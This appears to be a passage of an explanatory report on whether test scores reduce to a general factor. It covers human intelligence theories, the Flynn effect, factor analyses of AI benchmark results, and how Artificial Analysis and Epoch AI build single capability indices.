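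*Process overlap theory*, a recent version of Thomson's idea, specifies which processes the tests share. Many different tests draw on *executive* processes, which people use to concentrate, ignore distractions and keep information in mind while doing something else. Other processes matter only for one kind of test, such as verbal or spatial tests. The theory doesn't require any single process to be used in every test. It also drops Thomson's assumption that strengths add up. It treats the executive processes as a bottleneck, so someone who keeps losing track of the instructions will do badly on a word puzzle however many words she knows.

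If there is such a bottleneck, tests should correlate more strongly among people with low scores, because their executive processes limit them on every test. People with high scores are rarely limited this way, so their results should depend more on particular strengths. Many studies have found this pattern, although van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it had not replicated consistently. Where it holds, a single score describes people with low scores better than people with high scores.

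### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation that does not depend on overlap between tests. In their theory, *mutualism*, abilities correlate because each one helps the others develop. For example, a child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies for solving problems, and those strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. The researchers compared the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water might also have more kinds of fish and plants because the parts of a lake affect each other, without a hidden "lake factor" causing all three.

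The theory takes its mathematics from population biology. Let *x*ᵢ be a person's level of ability *i*. It changes over time at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term describes how the ability would grow alone, starting at a speed set by *a*ᵢ and levelling off at a limit *K*ᵢ. The second term adds the help it gets from the other abilities, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when the two terms cancel out, which happens when

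*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

So an adult's level of each ability is its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each, and drew each person's sixteen limits independently. When the abilities did not help each other, the adult scores were uncorrelated and there was no general factor. When they did help each other, with every *M*ᵢⱼ set to 0.05, the scores correlated at about 0.5 and a model with a single factor fitted them well. The researchers also simulated something closer to Spearman's theory, in which the abilities did not help each other but the limits correlated at 0.5, and the results looked almost the same as when the abilities helped each other.

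It may seem surprising that such weak links have so large an effect. With sixteen abilities and links of 0.05, the equation for adult levels works out as

*x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen limits)/1.05

All of a person's abilities include the same sum, so they rise and fall together, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.51. The general factor is strong because there are many weak links. If there were only two abilities, the same links would give a correlation of only about 0.1.

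The sum serves much the same purpose as g, but it doesn't correspond to a single thing in the brain. One person's sum may be high because of an excellent memory and another's because of a gift for language. A high loading is also harder to interpret, because the ability may help many others or be helped by them.

The result does not depend on equal links, which are unrealistic. The correlations stayed positive when the links varied and some were negative, meaning that certain abilities hindered each other. When the researchers used links of 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between groups, they got four group factors with a general factor above them, as in real intelligence tests. With equal links, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so researchers could not tell which of the two was true from scores collected on one occasion,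 however many they had.

### Evidence for a causal g

Defenders of a causal g can reply that showing how correlations might arise without g doesn't show that they do. Child development looked like a promising way to test the theories because their predictions differ there. If mutualism is correct, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they grow, so the general factor should be weak in young children and strengthen with age.

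Gignac (2014) tested mutualism in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, using the test scores of 5,200 people aged from two and a half to 90. He estimated the share of the variance in total scores that was due to g at each age. The share rose only slightly between two and a half and about ten, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but warned that his study had important limitations.

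One limitation is that age two and a half may be too late to start. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of babies aged seven and twelve months in which the correlations between tests were much lower than in older children, though babies can't take the same tests. They had also found that mutualism can produce a general factor very early. When they raised the strength of the links from 0.05 to 0.065, the correlations formed before the average level of ability began to climb, and then stayed stable.

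This only partly answers Gignac. With sixteen abilities and links of 0.065, the equation for adult levels implies that the abilities correlate at about 0.99, far above the moderate correlations between real test scores. To match both those correlations and the early start, the model would also need, for example, large measurement errors or a different pattern of links.

Gignac has also argued that a single factor would be very unlikely to explain all the correlation between abilities if mutualism were true. Under mutualism, he expected some correlation to remain after accounting for g, but he found none in several datasets. This objection is weaker, because mutualism also leaves no remaining correlation when the links between abilities are equally strong.

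Genetics provides another argument for g. Twin studies suggest that genes account for 50% to 80% of the variation in test scores in the populations studied. Jensen found that the tests with the highest loadings on g also tended to be the most heritable, and many psychologists have taken this as a sign that genes affect intelligence largely through g. Mutualism can explain the high heritability without g if different genes affect the limits of different abilities. But the 2006 simulations of mutualism reproduced Jensen's finding only when the genetic influences on those limits were slightly correlated. Very weak correlations were enough, but assuming them is a small concession to the idea of a common cause.

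There is also some evidence on the other side. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) report that a network of directly linked abilities fitted scores on a standard adult intelligence test better than a hierarchy with g at the top. But they had removed links that were not statistically significant in those same scores, which would have helped the network fit. They also think that sampling, mutualism and a few especially influential abilities, such as working memory, could all operate at once. A century of research has established that g summarizes human test scores well, but not that g is a cause.

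### A century of rising scores

All this evidence comes from comparing people with each other. Tracking AI progress also involves comparing different years, which psychologists have long done with people. Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the *Flynn effect* after James Flynn, who documented it systematically. The usual estimate, which Oberleiter and colleagues cite, is a rise of about three IQ points per decade, and about 30 points in total between 1909 and 2013.

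IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a 30-point rise is two standard deviations. At face value, an average person from 1909 would score about 70 today, lower than roughly 98% of people. Few psychologists believe that people in 1909 were that much less intelligent, and if they weren't, the tests must also measure something other than intelligence.

Researchers test for *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way across groups or periods. If a test is invariant over time, two people with the same ability have the same expected score whichever year they take it. Suppose one standard deviation of extra ability is worth 8 points on a vocabulary test, 6 on arithmetic and 4 on picture puzzles. If average ability rises by half a standard deviation, the average scores should rise by 4, 3 and 2 points. If they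 rise by 1, 1 and 8 instead, a rise in that ability alone can't explain the gains. The picture puzzles must have become easier for people of the same ability, perhaps because children now see similar puzzles at school.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this reasoning to five sets of test results. Three contained new data from the Netherlands: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, a set of aptitude tests from 1984 and 1995, and a children's intelligence test from 1982 and 1993. The other two, from Estonia and Denmark, had been published by other researchers. The team fitted factor models to the generations together and found that the same relation between ability and scores could not hold for all of them. Some subtests showed a *uniform bias*, meaning that people of one generation scored higher or lower than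 equally able people of another, by the same amount at every level of ability.

This shows that gains in the abilities the tests are meant to measure can't account for the whole rise, though they may account for part of it. A gain in IQ points therefore can't be read as an equal gain in g. Researchers have suggested many causes of the Flynn effect, including better nutrition, more schooling, smaller families and better test-taking strategies, and there is no reason why these should affect every subtest in the proportions that g would.

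The gains were uneven. Between 1909 and 2013, scores rose by about 35 points on tests of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and by about 25 points on tests of crystallised intelligence, which is mostly acquired knowledge. Several studies have found that scores rose less on tests with higher loadings on g, although at least one study contradicts this. More recent trends have gone in different directions. Oberleiter and colleagues describe research in which verbal knowledge and learning efficiency improved, working memory and spatial orientation got worse, and processing speed stayed the same.

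### When a test passes

In their own study, Oberleiter and colleagues used a test that did turn out to be invariant. They had results for 19,474 German secondary school pupils, most of them aged about 15, who took the test in 2012, 2018 or 2022. The pupils had 14 minutes for sixteen items, each a series of geometric figures with two missing elements to identify. Scores fell by the equivalent of about 5 IQ points per decade. Because the relation between items and ability appeared to be the same in all three years, the researchers concluded that the pupils' figural reasoning really had declined.

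That conclusion may be right, but invariance is necessary, not sufficient, for reading a change in scores as a change in ability. An invariance test detects changes that make some items harder relative to others. If something makes every item harder in just the way that lower ability would, the invariance test won't detect it, and the change will look like a decline in ability. The switch from paper in 2012 to computers in 2018 and 2022 may have had this effect. After the researchers' statistical adjustments, nearly three-quarters of the total decline came between 2012 and 2018, when the format changed. The decline between 2018 and 2022, when it didn't, was very small. Pupils may also have put less effort into the later tests.

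### People and populations

Tests can correlate positively even if average scores rise more on some than on others, because correlations don't depend on averages. Suppose a school tests all its pupils and finds a strong general factor. It then adds an hour of vocabulary lessons a day, and every pupil's vocabulary score rises by exactly ten points while arithmetic scores stay the same. The correlations between the tests don't change, because each pupil's position relative to the others is the same. A second factor analysis would find the same general factor with the same loadings, and would not show that vocabulary had improved and arithmetic had not.

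Under mutualism, loadings can be a misleading guide to how much each ability will improve. In the simulation with links of 0.05, all sixteen abilities had the same loading. Suppose that better schooling raises everyone's limit for one ability by one unit. According to the equation for adult levels, that ability goes up by about 1.14 units and each of the other fifteen by about 0.19, a sixfold difference, although the differences between people still fit a single factor perfectly well.

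Uneven progress is also compatible with a causal g, because whatever improves scores may act on the specific parts of the tests without changing g. So whatever g turns out to be, a factor that describes how individuals differ at one time need not describe how a population changes.

The same is true of AI models. Suppose scores on coding and visual puzzles correlate at 0.9 among the models released in one year. A model that is ahead of its rivals at coding will then probably be ahead at puzzles too. But next year's models won't necessarily improve at both, because their developers may train them mainly to code. To interpret a rise on a capability scale as a rise in general capability, one has to check whether scores on the different benchmarks rose in the proportions the scale predicts.

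## Whether AI test scores reduce to one factor

Researchers can analyse AI models' benchmark scores as psychologists analyse people's test scores. More than a dozen studies have done this since 2023. Most found one large factor, but some found three, five or eight. Even where one factor dominates, the scores don't show why. Models may have a single underlying ability, or developers may improve many separate abilities at the same time.

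### How researchers look for a factor

The most common method is *principal component analysis* (PCA). A researcher first rescales every benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so twelve benchmarks have a total variance of 12. PCA then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that accounts for as much of that total as possible. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance, one number per model can reproduce most of the table of scores.

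When every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For twelve benchmarks, the share is 54% at a correlation of 0.5, roughly the level found among human mental tests, and 81% at 0.79. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 63% for four benchmarks and 51% for forty. Even four uncorrelated benchmarks give 25%, so the percentages in different studies are only roughly comparable.

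Many researchers use *parallel analysis* to judge how many components are real. They generate random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep only the components that are larger than their counterparts in the random data. Factor analysis, which psychologists use on human tests, counts only the variance that tests share, while PCA counts all of it. Researchers who extract several factors can also rotate them, which changes how large each factor looks but not how well the factors together fit the scores.

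### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models, including several sizes of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The analysis found three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (predicting the next word in a text, 31%) and reasoning (17%). With almost as many tasks as language models, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly. A second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way.

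They found that models with instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). This would be odd if one ability were behind all the scores. But raw next-word prediction is an unusual thing to test, and the later factor studies leave it out, which removes the clearest conflict between abilities.

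In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a single general factor in the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. They got this sample by removing near-copies from 3,862 models on a public website. Test scores correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The researchers had expected four group factors beneath it, for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, but that statistical model failed. The one that fitted had a general factor, one group factor for knowledge and reading combined, and three extra links between similar tests.

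This factor is strong partly because of the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and professional subjects. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly interchangeable. Ilić and Gignac acknowledged that a narrow choice of tests may have inflated the factor, and noted that none of their tests measured spatial ability.

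### Newer models

Epoch AI has a more varied set of benchmarks, and it calculated the rank correlation for each pair where at least five models had taken both. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one maths benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another maths benchmark. Some of these correlations are very uncertain, though. If two unrelated benchmarks had only five models in common, their rank correlation would be 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time.

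Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to its main benchmarks. The second was only about as large as random data might produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models that scored high on it did well at agentic tasks, which take many steps, for example on a computer desktop, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

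Several studies from 2026 cover more models or newer ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used scores published by Artificial Analysis, and Zhu's scores date from July 2026. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Three other studies each covered one field: creativity in *AGC-Bench* (2026), cybersecurity in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) and safety in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026).

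| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Share of variance for one component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March) | 156 | 10 general benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer (April) | 19 | 5 general benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* (July) | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Zhu (August) | 96 | 12 general benchmarks | 79% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August) | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 47% |
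| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (September) | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |

The safety benchmarks are the exception. Three factors fitted their scores much better than one, which shows that analysing AI models doesn't automatically produce a single factor. The first factor was how strictly a model refuses requests, which raises its score on some of the benchmarks and lowers it on another. A second factor, defined mainly by a test of truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness. Safety benchmarks largely measure how a model tends to behave, and developers can choose to make a model strict or lenient, whereas they don't set out to make one that is bad at science.

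Controlling for models' reasoning ability removed very little of the correlation between areas of creativity, and one factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variance. If one general ability explained all the scores, controlling for reasoning should have removed most of that correlation. Creativity may therefore be a second broad ability, or the reasoning measure may have been a poor stand-in for general capability.

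Zhu found signs of some weaker structure beyond the dominant factor. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, and four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then withheld each of these four in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the withheld scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage reversed with a different family of prediction methods, which fitted less well. Still, a second factor can be too weak to pass parallel analysis and yet carry some information.

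### Old models and new ones

Factor studies of people usually test everyone at about the same time, but most studies of AI pool models released over several years, which strengthens the general factor. Height correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Similarly, scores on different tests correlate in a sample that runs from early language models to recent ones because they generally rise with release date.

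The effect can be large. Krakauer found that a steady upward trend with release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of his five benchmarks. If the figure were 60% for all five and the scores had nothing else in common, each pair of benchmarks would correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for 68% of the total variance.

Krakauer's first component accounted for 90% of the variance, so date can't fully explain it. When he removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the largest factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That estimate is very imprecise, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33. Both results suggest that models that score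 above the trend for their date on one benchmark tend to do so on others too.

Zhu points out that adjusting for date also removes real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods. That progress is what someone tracking AI wants to measure. But the shared trend can't show that a single ability is improving, because several unrelated abilities that all improved every year would produce the same trend.

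Krakauer also asked whether the general factor is weakening. He divided the models into four periods and applied PCA to four benchmarks within each. The first component explained 79% of the variance among three models released by early 2023, 92% among eight released by March 2024, 80% among seven released by September 2024, and 64% among the models released after that. He links the last drop to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

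The last period includes only four models. With random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average, so the observed 64% is no evidence that the factor has weakened. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. In Zhu's much larger sample from mid-2026, which uses other benchmarks, the first component explains nearly 80% of the variance, so there is no sign there that the factor has split into several.

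Another of Krakauer's arguments, that the general factor hides specialisation, is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the first component weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. A model that is above expectation on one benchmark must then be below it elsewhere. With five benchmarks, this constraint alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

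The pairs that stayed positively correlated were competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. These two pairs also had the strongest correlations after Krakauer removed the time trend, at 0.86 and 0.90, whereas school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at only 0.47. The tests may well measure two groups of abilities, but nineteen models are too few to be sure.

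### Other reasons the studies disagree

The choice of benchmarks limits what any study can find. Epoch AI included vision and computer use, and its first component was much smaller than those in studies that relied on written exams. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a profile of 18 abilities as an alternative to factor analysis, points out that an ability can't appear as a factor if every model has it or every model lacks it, because it produces no differences between models. Long-term memory storage may be an example, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. If all the models in a study scored zero, the analysis would find no memory factor, however important memory was. A memory factor could then appear as soon as one developer solved the problem.

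Researchers also use different rules for counting factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any component that accounts for more variance than a single task does, and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is so lenient that random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce more than a dozen components that pass it. Maimon and colleagues describe eight as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation, not as the one correct number.

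In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed scores on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns argues that this factor was mostly a proxy for model size. When he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

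Kearns then built a model that included size, and he transformed the percentages to give more weight to differences near the top and bottom of each task's range. The dominant factor split, and the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Almost the same thing happened when he transformed the scores but left size out, so the transformation seems to explain most of the change. PCA on the original percentages gave a first component with at least 73% of the variance. Two researchers could therefore analyze the same leaderboard correctly, with one reporting a single dominant factor and the other reporting two of similar size.

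Missing scores are another problem, because PCA needs a complete table and few models have been tested on every benchmark. Zhu kept only the configurations with all twelve scores, which left 96 of 421. Epoch AI filled each gap using scores from the five most similar models. If only strong models have been tested on a hard benchmark, this method estimates a weak model's score from theirs, and the estimate is likely to be too high. That would make the benchmark correlate less with the others and shrink the first component. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) instead fills the gaps with PCA itself. The estimated scores then follow the components PCA has already found, which makes those components look stronger.

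Near-duplicate models are a further difficulty because they make a sample look larger than it is and pull the factors towards the families with the most versions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on a leaderboard and warned that many were slightly retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few originals. But near-duplicates don't seem to create the general factor. Ilić and Gignac got similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, and when Zhu kept one entry per model, the largest factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

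Hardy and colleagues also analyzed answers to individual questions, whereas most studies use each benchmark's total score. They compared six possible structures by how well each predicted answers that were not used to fit it. The measure was the probability that a structure would rate a question a model got right above one it got wrong. A single general factor scored 0.90, and adding a factor for each of the six benchmarks raised this to 0.95. Six unrelated factors with no general factor also scored 0.95, but they did not explain the correlations between benchmarks. On this evidence, a general factor is needed to explain those correlations, and predicting answers well also requires something specific to each benchmark.

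### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve models by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers work on all these abilities at once because customers want models that can do everything. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Sampling and mutualism attribute correlations to abilities overlapping or interacting within a mind, whereas the contingent explanation attributes them to a cause outside the model, the developer's budget and plans.

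Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and beat specialised systems at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for. Shared training data makes it harder to tell whether test scores reduce to one factor. Most developers use much of the same internet text, and training on more of it can improve a model's chemistry and history together even if the two abilities have nothing else in common.

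Epoch AI considers its second component weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If models had only one ability to improve, a company's priorities should not affect the pattern of its models' scores. The opposite effects of instruction tuning in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues support a similar conclusion, though both findings are only correlations.

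The closest thing to an experiment is *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026). They suspected that benchmarks rank models differently because some models have had more practice at certain kinds of test. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained a separate copy of each of 61 open models on practice questions, then tested the copy on that benchmark. Before this training, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order on average. Afterwards the figure was about 88%, and agreement had risen for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first component then accounted for 86% of the variance. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a method without these practice questions also brought the rankings on two maths benchmarks closer together.

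These results partly support both sides. Models do seem to differ in a general potential to learn, as the deep explanation predicts. But much of the disagreement between benchmarks came from differences in preparation, which depends on what developers chose to train. Preparation matters to users and people assessing dangers, because they often want to know what a model can do as released. The models were also small, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Over a range that wide, general potential may largely reflect size.

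Epoch AI proposes a test that could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that no model had seen its questions in training, and check whether scores on it correlate with the general component. They should correlate in a deep world, even though no developer had worked on that skill, but only weakly in a contingent one. However, outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

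A more direct test would be to train a model heavily on one ability, such as programming, and then test it on others, such as chemistry, vision and long-term planning. If a reflective g underlies all of these scores, training that raises it should raise them all, whereas if the abilities are separate, most of the gain should stay in programming. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test, because they tested each trained copy only on the benchmark it had practised for. Testing every copy on the other 23 benchmarks would be an easy first step, though a few rounds of narrow practice only poorly imitate how a large developer trains its models.

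The evidence so far fits a mixture better than either extreme. A general factor remains after researchers account for release date, but scores also show smaller patterns that depend on what developers work on. The larger these smaller patterns are, the more easily a harmful ability could lag for years and then rise quickly once a developer began training for it, while the general score hardly moved.

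## How benchmark scores are turned into one number

There are two common ways to combine AI test scores into a single number, although one factor explains only part of the variation in the scores. Artificial Analysis chooses a set of tests, decides how much each should count, and takes a weighted average of the scores. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a hidden level of capability and estimates the levels that best fit the scores.

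### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index, current since November 2026. The tests fall into four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Office routines across simulated business apps | 5% |
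| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not inventing answers | 15% |
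| General | HLE-Diamond | Exam questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

The single number is a simple average of the scores in each area. In early November, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, according to Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs. Those four scores average 26.05, and the model's official score was 26.0.

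Most of the tests give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, like a chess player's, based partly on comparing two models' work side by side. To convert it, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50% and adds 7.5 points to the index. Like the weights, the 2,000 is a choice, and dividing by 1,000 instead would make a typical gap in ratings count twice as much.

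The index measures models as the public can use them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks, mostly scientific questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards cover potentially harmful requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the score may understate the underlying model's abilities in the fields where developers most want to detect dangerous capabilities.

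Anyone can check a weighted average or recalculate it with different weights. But it requires a score for every model on every test, and it stops separating the best models once the tests become too easy for them. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps replacing the tests in its index. None of the nine current tests was in the index in the same form in January 2026, although four are successors to tests that were in it then.

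Each new version of the index breaks the series of scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, but 50 on version 4.3 in September. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at the start of September. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reported that its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, was leading the index with 65 on 11 November. Plotting the 66 and the 65 on one chart would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models had got slightly worse.

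### A fitted scale

Epoch AI's method was designed for a table full of gaps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, but theirs had 1,324, so about four cells in five were empty. Averaging each model's available scores would have been misleading, because a weak model with results only on easy benchmarks could beat a strong model with results only on hard ones. (Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the table, paid for the research and two of its employees took part, but Epoch AI owns the index that came out of it.)

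The method assumes that scores follow one formula:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model *m*, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The slope α_b, which psychologists call discrimination, is how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, *x* is zero and the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three units above. It should score 27% if its capability is one unit below. The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

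The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. They usually apply it to single questions, where it gives the chance of a right answer. Epoch AI applies it to a model's score on a whole benchmark.

Running the formula in reverse converts scores back into capability. Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on the same benchmark. The first gets 88 tasks right for every 12 it gets wrong, and the natural logarithm of 88/12 is 1.99. For the second, the logarithm of 27/73 is −0.99. With a slope of 1, the models are about three units apart. With a slope of 2, each unit of capability has twice the effect, so the same scores put them only 1.5 units apart.

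In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI. Two models that scored 88% and 27% would be about 37 points apart if the scores came from WeirdML, and about 14 points apart if they came from ARC-AGI.

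### Models that never took the same test

The formula can also compare two models that share no benchmark, if other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Suppose Fir took only an easy benchmark and Hazel only a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model, Oak, took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Oak's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. Fir and Hazel each have a capability equal to the difficulty of the benchmark they took, so Hazel is three units more capable than Fir.

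This comparison of Fir and Hazel depends entirely on Oak. If Oak's developer had trained it specially for the easy benchmark, and it would otherwise have scored 50% there, the real gap between Fir and Hazel would be one unit. In Epoch AI's table, many models connect most of the benchmarks, so one unusual model distorts the results less.

The example also assumed that the slopes were known. In practice, the estimate of a model's capability depends on how hard its benchmarks were, and the estimate of a benchmark's difficulty depends on how capable the models that took it were, so Epoch AI has to estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. In the 2025 version, it started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

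Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best fit. Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes that the noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. The published ECI is the average of a model's plausible values. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation, because scores near the flat ends of the curve are weak evidence of capability. The fit does not use release dates or computing power, so nothing in the method forces newer models to score higher.

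### Fixing the scale

The scores can't determine where the scale's zero is or how large its units are. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

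On its public index, the ECI, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixes the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one of those units equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4 was 0.21 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives it an ECI of 125. Epoch AI put it at 126 in September 2026, after adding many newer models and changing the fitting method, so the estimate has been stable. The anchors are arbitrary, and whether ten points represent the same progress everywhere on the scale depends on the assumptions behind the fit.

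The two anchor models have no margin of error, because Epoch AI sets their values by definition. Every other model has an interval for its position relative to them. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was highest at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The next three, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less than 1.5 points behind, with intervals almost as wide. The order of these four models is uncertain, but probably less so than the overlap suggests, because some of the uncertainty is about how far the whole group is above GPT-5. An error there would move all four scores together.

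### Gains and assumptions

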